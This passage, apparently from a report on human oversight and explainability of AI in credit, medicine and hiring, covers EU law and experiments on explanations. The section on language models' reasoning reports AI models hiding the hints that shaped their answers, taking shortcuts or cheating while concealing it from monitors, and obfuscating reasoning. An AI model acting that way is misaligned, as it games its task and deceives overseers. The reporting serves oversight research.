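Counterfactuals can also hide a lot about a model. Under the neural network, the customer would still need either an income of 50,000 or five years in the job, because either change removes the extra penalty. A letter giving only these two options would be identical for both models, so the customer would not learn about the penalty. The options also hold only for the current model. A customer who waits five years may find that the bank has raised the threshold or bought a different system.

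### What the AI Act provides for supervisors

The AI Act treats AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Once its duties for such systems apply, Article 13 will require providers to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known limitations. Under Article 14(4)(c), supervisors must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available for doing so. Górski points out that these articles regulate dealings between provider and deployer, and don't directly concern the bank's relationship with its customers.

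Correct interpretation may be a fairly modest standard. One sentence in the instructions could stop a loan officer from misreading a score of 380 out of 400 as a 95% chance of repayment. Neither article requires attribution, counterfactuals or any other explanation technique. An officer could know what an opaque model's score means and how often such scores are wrong without knowing why this customer got 380. It is arguable whether that would satisfy Article 14, but the bank would have little to tell the customer. Before buying a model, a bank should therefore work out what it must explain to customers, and not assume that the provider's instructions will be enough.

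### What the customer can demand

Customers have to rely on other EU laws, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the consumer credit directive. Their rights under these laws overlap but apply in different circumstances.

| Source of the right | When it applies | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | When an organisation collects or obtains data for solely automated decisions with serious effects | Meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences |
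| GDPR, Article 15 | When the customer asks about such a decision | An account of how the organisation used the customer's own data |
| Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | When a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation, a chance to reply and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | When a deployer bases a decision with serious effects on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, and no other EU law gives the right | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

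The leading judgment on Article 15 arose from a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as insufficient, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes her score as good. An Austrian court found that the agency had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The court enforcing this ruling then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the agency must do in practice.

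In February 2025 the court answered that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result, in effect a counterfactual. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that the explanation must fit the individual case and let the person check that the data are accurate and that the organisation processed them lawfully.

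A bank that explains an opaque model through a poorly fitting surrogate would have trouble meeting the requirement to describe what it "actually applied". The court's Advocate General, who advises it before it rules, had proposed a demanding test. Under that test, AlgoSoc (2024) reports, the affected person should be able to verify that the method and criteria are consistent with the result and caused it.

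National courts had sometimes required less. Górski cites rulings by an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court under which organisations had to disclose only the general weights of the factors. Such weights can mislead. For example, income may carry half the weight across all applicants while credit history decides a particular case. Disclosing only these weights now looks hard to defend as an answer to an Article 15 request, since the CJEU requires the organisation to explain how it used this person's data.

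Companies can't avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. They must show the information they claim is protected to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Górski argues that the credit directive displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for consumer loans, because Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. That seems correct for the customer in the example. But a sole trader who borrows for a business isn't acting as a consumer, and might still need Article 86. A job applicant might also need it if a recruiter rejects them after reading an AI system's ranking, because the recruiter's involvement may take the decision outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions.

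### The Dutch draft guidance

On 21 April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explaining decisions that organisations make without meaningful human involvement. According to a law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), organisations would have to give two explanations. Everyone would get a general one, usually before the decision, that lists the categories of data and the overall weight of each factor. Anyone who asked would also get an explanation of their own case, showing the data used, the weight of each factor, intermediate steps such as scores, and how the data led to the outcome. In the loan example, the bank would publish the formula's main factors in advance and, if the customer asked, explain how it arrived at 380.

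The authority recommends plain, definite wording and a short overview, with further detail for those who want it. In an example that PPC Land reports, a bank tells an applicant that they scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The authority would prefer the bank to say that the loan amount they requested had the greatest effect. This is much clearer, but the applicant still doesn't know whether asking for 1,000 less would have been enough.

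The draft places models on a scale from insightful to opaque. Insightful models have few interacting factors, and changing an input changes the output proportionately and always in the same direction. The simple loan formula meets these conditions. Large decision trees, regressions with many variables and some neural networks fall in the middle, and attribution or counterfactuals can make them at least partly transparent. Models are opaque when no current technique recovers the relationship between their inputs and outputs. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) gives large neural networks as an example and reports that organisations using them for such decisions are unlikely to meet their duty to explain.

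This conclusion is almost true by definition, since opaque models are those that nobody can adequately explain. Deciding whether a particular neural network is opaque is harder. The authority also cites a study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the affected person to check it, so organisations with partly transparent models may have to add information too.

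A bank can find true counterfactuals for any model it can run repeatedly. It could truthfully tell a customer that an income of 50,000 would have led to acceptance, even if nobody understood the model. The CJEU has accepted that this kind of information may be appropriate, but it also requires an account of how the organisation used the person's data, which the bank would not have. The authority therefore seems right that a bank should find out whether it can explain a model before using it to make decisions.

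According to the authority, asking a language model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem. A model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 may add that 3 times 3 is 9, which supports the answer but doesn't show how the model produced it. Likewise, a language model that recommends refusing a loan could write a sensible paragraph about job stability even if job stability played no part in the recommendation.

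Organisations may limit an explanation to protect a genuine trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system, but they may not withhold it altogether. They must say that they have limited it and why. In the loan case, the risk of gaming is small because the bank can ask the employer when the customer started work.

The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a notice for a workshop the authority held that month, promised the guidance later in the year. The authority does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

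### Can a competent supervisor replace the explanation?

Most patients accept a doctor's advice without following all the reasoning, and a customer might rely in the same way on a competent loan officer, who understands the score better and can change the outcome. The GDPR partly supports this argument, because its special duty to explain the logic of a decision is limited to solely automated decisions. But Górski notes that the CJEU has treated a credit score as such a decision where the lender draws strongly on it, so the duty still applies when an officer merely passes the score on.

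The argument fails mainly because customers know things that the officer doesn't. If the file contains only the starting date of the current job, even a careful officer may not think to ask about the previous one. A customer who learns that the refusal was based on this date can send the missing information. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and the officer corrects 30 of them. If half of the other 20 customers use the explanation to show what went wrong, the bank corrects another 10. Even a more competent officer might never have found these errors, because the evidence was not in the file.

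Customers also need reasons so they can protect themselves against the officer, who may be prejudiced or in a hurry. Górski compares a bank that uses a credit score with a judge who consults an expert witness. The judge may agree with the expert, but can't justify a ruling just by saying that the expert decided it. On this view, the bank owes the customer a justification, meaning the facts and rules that support the decision and an argument that connects them. A technical description of the model can't replace that justification, just as nobody expects judges to explain their rulings by describing their brain activity.

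Górski is right that customers need more than weights and formulas, but a justification is honest only if it gives the real grounds. Suppose an opaque model refuses a customer mainly because of their postcode, and the officer agrees with the refusal but cites the customer's recent change of job. The customer will then send employment records when they should be complaining about the postcode. So a bank that follows an opaque model still needs a reliable technical explanation before it can justify the refusal.

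Under the EU's credit directive, human intervention includes the customer's right to ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review. Combining these makes sense, because customers who don't know the reasons for a decision can't say much that would help the reviewer.

### Does a good explanation make the supervisor unnecessary?

A clear rule can still be a bad one, so a bank with the simple formula can't rely on its customers to find the errors, even though they can see exactly how it calculated their scores. In the trial described above, 90% of the job changers repaid loans that the formula would have refused them. The bank could have explained each refusal accurately, but only someone who can see the combined results and change the rule can fix the problem.

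Explanations also depend on customers to act on them. PPC Land reports that in a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions about them. Others will know about the right but lack the time or confidence to use it. Customers are much more likely to contest a refusal than an approval. Someone who receives a loan they can't afford has little reason to question the model until they fall behind on payments, so a bank that relied on complaints would hear mostly about mistaken refusals.

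Even a customer with a strong objection needs somebody to consider it. Monterie (2026) reported in *AP legt Uber recordboete van 825 miljoen op* that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about 825 million euros in August 2026 over automated decisions about drivers. Uber's systems had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and drivers lost their income from Uber while suspended. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber had made unlawful automated decisions and given drivers too little information. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine. Better information would have helped a wrongly suspended driver to object, but the driver would still have needed a person to look at the evidence and restore the account.

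However, a good explanation can affect when a supervisor has to step in. A company that uses a simple model for phone contracts at 10 euros a month could decide automatically where the law allows it, explain each refusal and have a person review those that customers contest, while a risk manager monitors the totals. If a refusal could make someone lose a house, a person should review it before the company tells the customer. Advance review matters even more with an opaque model because customers have little chance of finding the errors themselves, but the loan officer will also find it harder to tell which refusals are wrong.

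## Do explanations help a supervisor catch errors?

In most experiments, explaining an AI system's output has done little to help people notice errors. Explanations tend to make people more willing to follow the system, whether it is right or wrong. They work better when the supervisor can quickly check them against the case.

Supervisors often ask for explanations. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many checked the answers one by one, which they found frustrating and ineffective, and they wanted more insight into how the AI decided. But people can want explanations that wouldn't help them do the job better. Gaube and colleagues say only that explainability may be a prerequisite for effective oversight.

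### Experiments in which the system makes mistakes

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations helped less specialised doctors use good advice, but it didn't test whether explanations help doctors catch bad advice. In the study, 222 doctors reviewed chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, and some of the X-rays also had marks showing where the condition was visible. With the marks, doctors in internal and emergency medicine were right 5.7 percentage points more often. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. All the advice was correct, so a doctor who followed it blindly would have had a perfect score.

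In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose the cause of patients' respiratory failure. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from an ordinary model and some with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

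Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points on its own and by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points on their own and by 9.1 points with heatmaps. The two-point difference between the biased models with and without heatmaps could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with heatmaps doing anything from lowering accuracy by a further 2.7 points to raising it by 7.2.

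Some of these heatmaps should have been easy to reject. One model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To catch the error, they had to realise that the colours showed what the model relied on, and that a model shouldn't use bones to diagnose pneumonia.

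Explanations did no better in a simulated hiring task. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people judged whether each of 16 applicants met a list of criteria for a job at a car company. A quarter of the AI's advice was wrong. Three of the experiments, all with students, tested explanations. Two used a heatmap that coloured the words in the CV that most influenced the AI's advice, and the other used a bar chart that showed how fully the applicant met each criterion. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

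| Explanation | No advice | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | All advice, when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV | 70.6 | 73.7 | 74.4 | 61.1 |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 72.7 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 62.1 |
| Bar chart | 72.0 | 72.6 | 74.3 | 63.0 |

Participants scored about ten points lower with wrong advice than with no advice, and neither kind of explanation significantly reduced the gap. Giving people unlimited time didn't help either. The bar charts made participants more confident when the advice was wrong, so an employer that asked its recruiters how sure they felt would get a misleading impression of how well the charts worked.

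In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 27 articles and found that people who received AI advice with explanations did better than those who received the advice alone by 0.09 standard deviations. At that effect size, the average person with explanations would outperform about 54% of those without them, where 50% would mean no benefit. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with the most risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the least, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Weak methods therefore probably account for part of the apparent benefit. Feature attribution did slightly, but not significantly, better than counterfactuals. Haag measured overall accuracy, which can hide people doing better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong.

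Explanations have helped in some experiments. In *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), factory workers made 9,600 assessments of electronic products, and those with heatmaps did better than those who saw only the AI's prediction. A second experiment with medical images had a similar result. By contrast, the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when the researchers added highlights, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The conditions always came in that order, so practice may also have contributed to the gains.

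### Why explanations can raise agreement without exposing errors

An explanation gives people a reason to believe an output, whether or not it is true. *AI Transparency Paradox* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues) measured this with 257 medical students in China, who estimated the probability of different diagnoses before and after receiving advice from GPT-4, an older language model. The advice was right 73.4% of the time. Adding an explanation made students 4.3 points more accurate when the advice was right and 4.6 points less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations of wrong advice reduced accuracy most, by about 14 points, among students who had been unsure of the diagnosis.

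Khanna and colleagues report a net benefit of 3.2 points, but weighting the two effects by how often the advice was right gives only about 1.9. On these figures, explanations raise overall accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. This is good for a hospital that wants more correct diagnoses, but bad if it relies on the students to catch the AI's mistakes.

In terms of signal detection, introduced earlier, a persuasive explanation raises the amount of suspicion people need before they override, without making them better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. Suppose that fluent explanations turn the loan officer from the earlier example into the very reluctant one, who corrects 6 wrong recommendations instead of 30 and overrides 3 right ones instead of 95. The officer now lets 44 wrong recommendations through instead of 20. The bank may still conclude that the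 explanations have improved supervision, because its total errors fall from 115 to 47.

Telling people where a system is weak can make them rely on it less there without helping them tell which outputs are wrong. Rieger, Manzey and colleagues (2023), in *Be careful what you explain*, had 128 people estimate the share of bacteria in an image in a simulated medical task. The AI's advice was perfect except for one colour of bacteria, for which it was wrong half the time. Participants who knew about the weak colour followed the AI more closely on the other colours, which was sensible. On the weak colour, they departed further from the AI's advice, but only when it was right.

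This qualifies the Dutch data protection authority's advice, described earlier, that reviewers should know which groups a model misjudges. A loan officer who learns that the model underrates people who have changed jobs also needs a way to tell whether it has underrated a particular applicant. Otherwise the officer may start approving job changers whom the model correctly rejected.

Explanations sometimes fail because people barely read them. In their online study *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised by how little time participants often spent on the explanation. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues list other reasons that researchers have proposed, including a lack of knowledge about AI, misleading design and too much information at once. A bank could fix some of these problems with training or a simpler screen. But if the officer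 can't test a persuasive explanation, making it easier to read may only make it more persuasive.

### Explanations a supervisor can check

Suppose the model refuses an applicant because of low income. One explanation lists income as contributing −40 points. Another shows that the model used an income of 24,000 a year, based on a payslip for 2,000 in March. The officer opens the payslip and sees that it covers only half a month. The second explanation exposes the error because it contains a claim that the officer can check against the file in less than a minute.

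An explanation helps a supervisor catch errors only if it makes checking the answer much easier than redoing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) showed this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Checking whether a highlighted route hits a wall is much quicker than finding the way through a large maze. In the harder mazes, people who saw the highlighted route relied less on wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

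*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that, among 200 participants, explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when decisions were easy, and may have increased it on the hardest ones. This seems to be the opposite of the earlier result, but these explanations described the model's inner workings. People need to know roughly what the answer should be to judge whether a model weights its inputs sensibly, whereas anyone can see when a route runs into a wall. The benefit therefore depends more on how hard the explanation is to check than on how hard the task is.

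This may also account for the results in the hiring task. Participants could have checked every bar against the CV, but that meant searching two pages of text for evidence on each criterion, which was most of the work of assessing a candidate. An employer could make checking easier by linking each bar to the line in the CV that the AI relied on.

*Fool Me Once? (2024)* compared text explanations, heatmaps and both together in a clinical setting. Text alone led to heavy over-reliance, and adding heatmaps reduced it, perhaps because people could compare the written claim with the highlighted part of the image. Explanations were also more useful when their facts were right for correct advice and wrong for incorrect advice. A supervisor can catch an error if the explanation contains a visible mistake, but is likely to miss it if the system supports a false conclusion with correct, relevant-looking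 facts.

Checkable explanations could make a large difference if they improve the supervisor's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The loan officer's ability, d′, was about 1.5 standard deviations. If better references to the file raised it to 2.5, the officer could still correct 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations while wrongly changing about 12 right ones, leaving the bank with about 32 errors instead of 115. But no explanation of the file can do this for every kind of error, because when all the facts are right and the question is whether the customer will repay, the officer can't look up the answer.

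An organisation can plant false explanations to find out whether its supervisors check them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the patient's features and their supposed contributions to the recommended dose in ten cases, without telling the clinicians. A bank could do the same with past applications and count how many officers object to an explanation that falsely cites a missed payment.

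### Deciding first and weighing the evidence

Another approach is to change when people see the AI's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing one ingredient. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait, or click a button before seeing the advice. These obstacles reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with just showing an explanation, but the designs that reduced it most got the worst ratings. The obstacles also helped people who generally enjoy thinking hard more than they helped others, so a bank can't assume that they will help its least attentive reviewers.

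A supervisor who decides before seeing the AI's output has an independent judgement to compare with it, which an explanation alone doesn't provide. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), which summarises a 2026 study of skin disease, also suggests that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But people who decide first can still abandon a correct answer.

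In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that systems often shouldn't recommend anything. The person chooses a possibility to consider, and the system supplies evidence for and against it. Miller calls this approach evaluative AI, but the paper doesn't test it experimentally.

The bank could build such a tool from the trial described earlier, in which it lent to 400 applicants just below its threshold. Of these, 320 repaid and 80 defaulted, so the odds of repayment were 4 to 1. Among those who repaid, 180 (56%) had recently changed jobs without losing pay, compared with 20 (25%) of those who defaulted. Such a change is therefore 2.25 times as common among those who repaid, and raises the odds to 9 to 1. Suppose the customer also has no savings, which is 1.5 times as common among those who defaulted. If the two facts are independent within each group,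 the odds fall to 6 to 1. That is a repayment probability of about 86%, slightly above the 83% the bank needs to break even. The officer can see which facts count for and against the loan, check them and add anything the system has left out.

However, without a recommendation, the officer makes the decision instead of checking one, so somebody else should supervise both the officer and the choice of evidence. The bank may also lose accuracy by withholding the model's conclusion when the model predicts much better than the officer.

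Khanna and colleagues suggest always showing the AI's recommendation but explaining it only when the AI is confident enough. In their calculations, such policies were worth 25–40% more than explaining every recommendation. They would work badly with an AI that is often confident when it is wrong, because its most dangerous errors would come with explanations.

### The written reasons of language models

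Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any output, so the risk of persuasion is especially high. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere had 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors diagnose skin diseases, and the results, published in August 2026, differed sharply between the two groups (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also saw a language model's explanation, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Doctors resisted bad explanations better. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the AI's answer alone, but the difference was not significant. But explanations made doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which could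 help them decide when to ask a colleague.

Citations let a supervisor check an AI system's answer against its sources, but a supervisor who checks them can still be misled. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers questions about skin disease with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, saw the system's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

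The physicians' opinion of the citations was closely related to what they did when they and the system disagreed.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: took the correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

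The system was right on 93% of questions where most physicians thought at least one citation supported its answer, compared with 66% of the other questions. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, even though they had all chosen an answer before seeing the system's. A genuine source can support a wrong answer. For example, a guideline may recommend a drug for most patients, but this patient may have a condition that rules it out.

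The experiment doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. Everyone saw citations, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to see support in its sources. To measure the effect of citations directly, researchers would have to show the same answers with and without citations. The comparison for wrong answers also rests on only 48 decisions.

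A supervisor who relies on written reasons also assumes that they reflect what produced the output. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more trustworthy than a justification added later. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints about the answer to questions and looked for cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a supervisor shouldn't take length as a sign of honesty.

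Those models are now old, but the problem remains. On 13 October 2026, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which describes a training accident in which the company penalised a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already reported a similar result with a deliberate penalty in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Their model stopped writing about its plans to cheat but often kept cheating.

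The same thing could happen in lending. If a provider trains a model never to cite an applicant's postcode, the model may learn to leave postcodes out of its reasons but still use them in its decisions. The loan officer would then be less likely to notice the discrimination. A bank should therefore ask its provider whether training rewarded or penalised the content of the model's reasoning.

Written reasoning can still be informative. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models have difficulty hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to solve without writing out the steps. This is more reassuring for a long fraud investigation than for a loan refusal, which a model can probably produce without much written reasoning.

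The officer can use a language model's reasons as a list of things to look up. If the model writes that the customer started work four months ago, the officer can check this against the employment contract. But reading the explanation carefully won't show whether the start date caused the refusal. To investigate that, the bank can run the application again with a different start date and then with a different postcode, several times each because a language model's answers can vary. If only the postcode changes the recommendation, the stated reason for the refusal was false.

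### Should high-stakes systems have to be explainable?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models are a poor substitute for models that people can understand directly. She reasons that an explanation can't be completely faithful to an opaque model, or it would be the model. If a simpler model used as an explanation agrees with the original for 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the original's decisions about the other 10%. Rudin also denies that interpretable models are usually less accurate than opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful, structured facts such as age and income.

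One of Rudin's examples is a rule that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone reading the rule can see that it treats young men and young women differently, and can question whether it should.

But understanding a model doesn't necessarily help people correct it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked thousands of people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. People who could see the model's simple formula were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. Rudin's proposal would therefore probably help a risk manager, who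 has time to study the formula and can change it, more than a loan officer with two hundred files to review. It would also help the refused customer, for the reasons in the previous section.

The philosopher Alex John London argues that tested reliability can be enough without an explanation of how a system works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that lithium's effects on mood remain partly unexplained. Medicine has also adopted treatments because of plausible theories that turned out to be wrong. London prefers careful evidence that a system works for a particular purpose to a convincing account of how it works. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues similarly about AI in science that people can take responsibility for using an opaque system,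 and that human thinking is opaque too.

London's view suits supervisors who can compare outputs with outcomes, such as a hospital committee that later learns which patients had a bleed. They must look at more than average accuracy, because a model that treats old age as a sign of pneumonia could perform well overall and still be wrong about many patients over 80. The view is harder to apply to lending, because a bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it runs a trial. A radiologist also can't tell from a program's low error rate which scan it got wrong.

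The philosopher Scott Robbins makes a different objection in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019). He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it might do, so it makes no sense to demand one from AI in general. The catch is that when a decision does need explaining, people can only judge the explanation if they already know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that they could then write those considerations into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning.

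The second part of this argument is too strong. Knowing some of the unacceptable reasons for a decision is enough to reject certain outputs, but not to replace the model. For example, a doctor may know that bone density is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia without being able to write down how to weigh every shadow in a lung, and a bank can forbid the use of race without knowing exactly how much each year in a job should count.

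Robbins's argument is more useful to the manager who decides whether to buy a system. If the bank can list the acceptable grounds for refusing a small loan and agree on their weights, it can use a formula, and its officers won't have to interpret a neural network. If it can't say what counts as a good reason for refusal, its officers can't judge the reasons in a model's explanation either.

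## What does the law require of people who review decisions about individuals?

Few laws require a person to check every decision that an AI system helps to make. EU and UK data protection law is strictest about decisions that nobody really reviews, so an organisation can avoid many of the rules by having a competent person decide. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to appoint supervisors, who won't have to read every case. US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal but doesn't require a human reviewer.

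The laws also differ in who has to prove that a review was real. The burden of proof can decide a dispute, because a customer who is refused a loan cannot tell whether the loan officer opened the file.

### Solely automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them similarly seriously. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their view, contest the outcome and have a human intervene.

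A human can therefore intervene at two points. If a loan officer really decides before the refusal letter goes out, Article 22 doesn't apply. If the model decides and one of the exceptions applies, the customer can ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Review before the letter protects customers who would never think of complaining, but a reviewer who steps in after a complaint also has the customer's own account, which the file often lacks.

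Article 22 still applies to an automated decision if a person merely signs it. The guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities, which the Dutch authority quotes in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), state that an organisation can't avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch guidance described earlier explains how to do this in practice. The GDPR also requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply, so the bank has to show that its officer reviewed the case.

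In December 2023 the Court of Justice considered a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated how likely a person was to repay, and a lender then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in the customer's protection, because the agency could say it hadn't decided anything and the lender usually couldn't explain the score. A bank therefore can't assume that having an officer make the final decision keeps the whole process outside Article 22. If the officer nearly always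 follows the agency's score, the agency needs one of the article's exceptions.

The judgment doesn't specify how much reliance is too much. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time, but how often officers agree with the score would be a poor test of whether they rely on it too much. As the earlier loan figures showed, an officer who rarely overrides can do better than one who often does. A bank can make a stronger case with records of what its officers read, evidence that their overrides took effect, and the results of tests with planted errors.

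Authorities and courts have since applied the rules on scoring in several disputes. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), Austria's data protection authority ruled in September 2025 that automated credit-scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

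In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. Under the proposed text, an organisation may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. This would mainly affect the contract exception, since companies could no longer be denied it simply because a person was available to decide.

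### Supervisors under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider and the deployer split the task of making sure somebody can catch a system's errors. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable supervisors to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and stay aware of automation bias. Supervisors must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

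The European Commission's *Article 26* states in paragraph 2 that a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. The deployer is otherwise free to organise its own staff. In the loan example, the software company would have to provide a working override, and the bank would have to appoint someone whose overrides its managers respect.

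Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum share of missed errors. A bank might satisfy both by having a risk manager watch the totals and suspend the model when necessary, while refusal letters go out automatically. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to those letters. Conversely, an officer who carefully decides every application may take the decisions outside Article 22, but the bank must still meet its duties under the AI Act.

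A high-risk system remains high-risk when a human is added to the process. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification on the provider's intended purpose for the system, including as described in its instructions and advertising. A model sold for assessing people's creditworthiness keeps that purpose when an officer reads its output. Article 14 also refers to high-risk systems that provide "recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons", which would make no sense if a human decision-maker removed the high-risk status. The Commission takes the same view, although its guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

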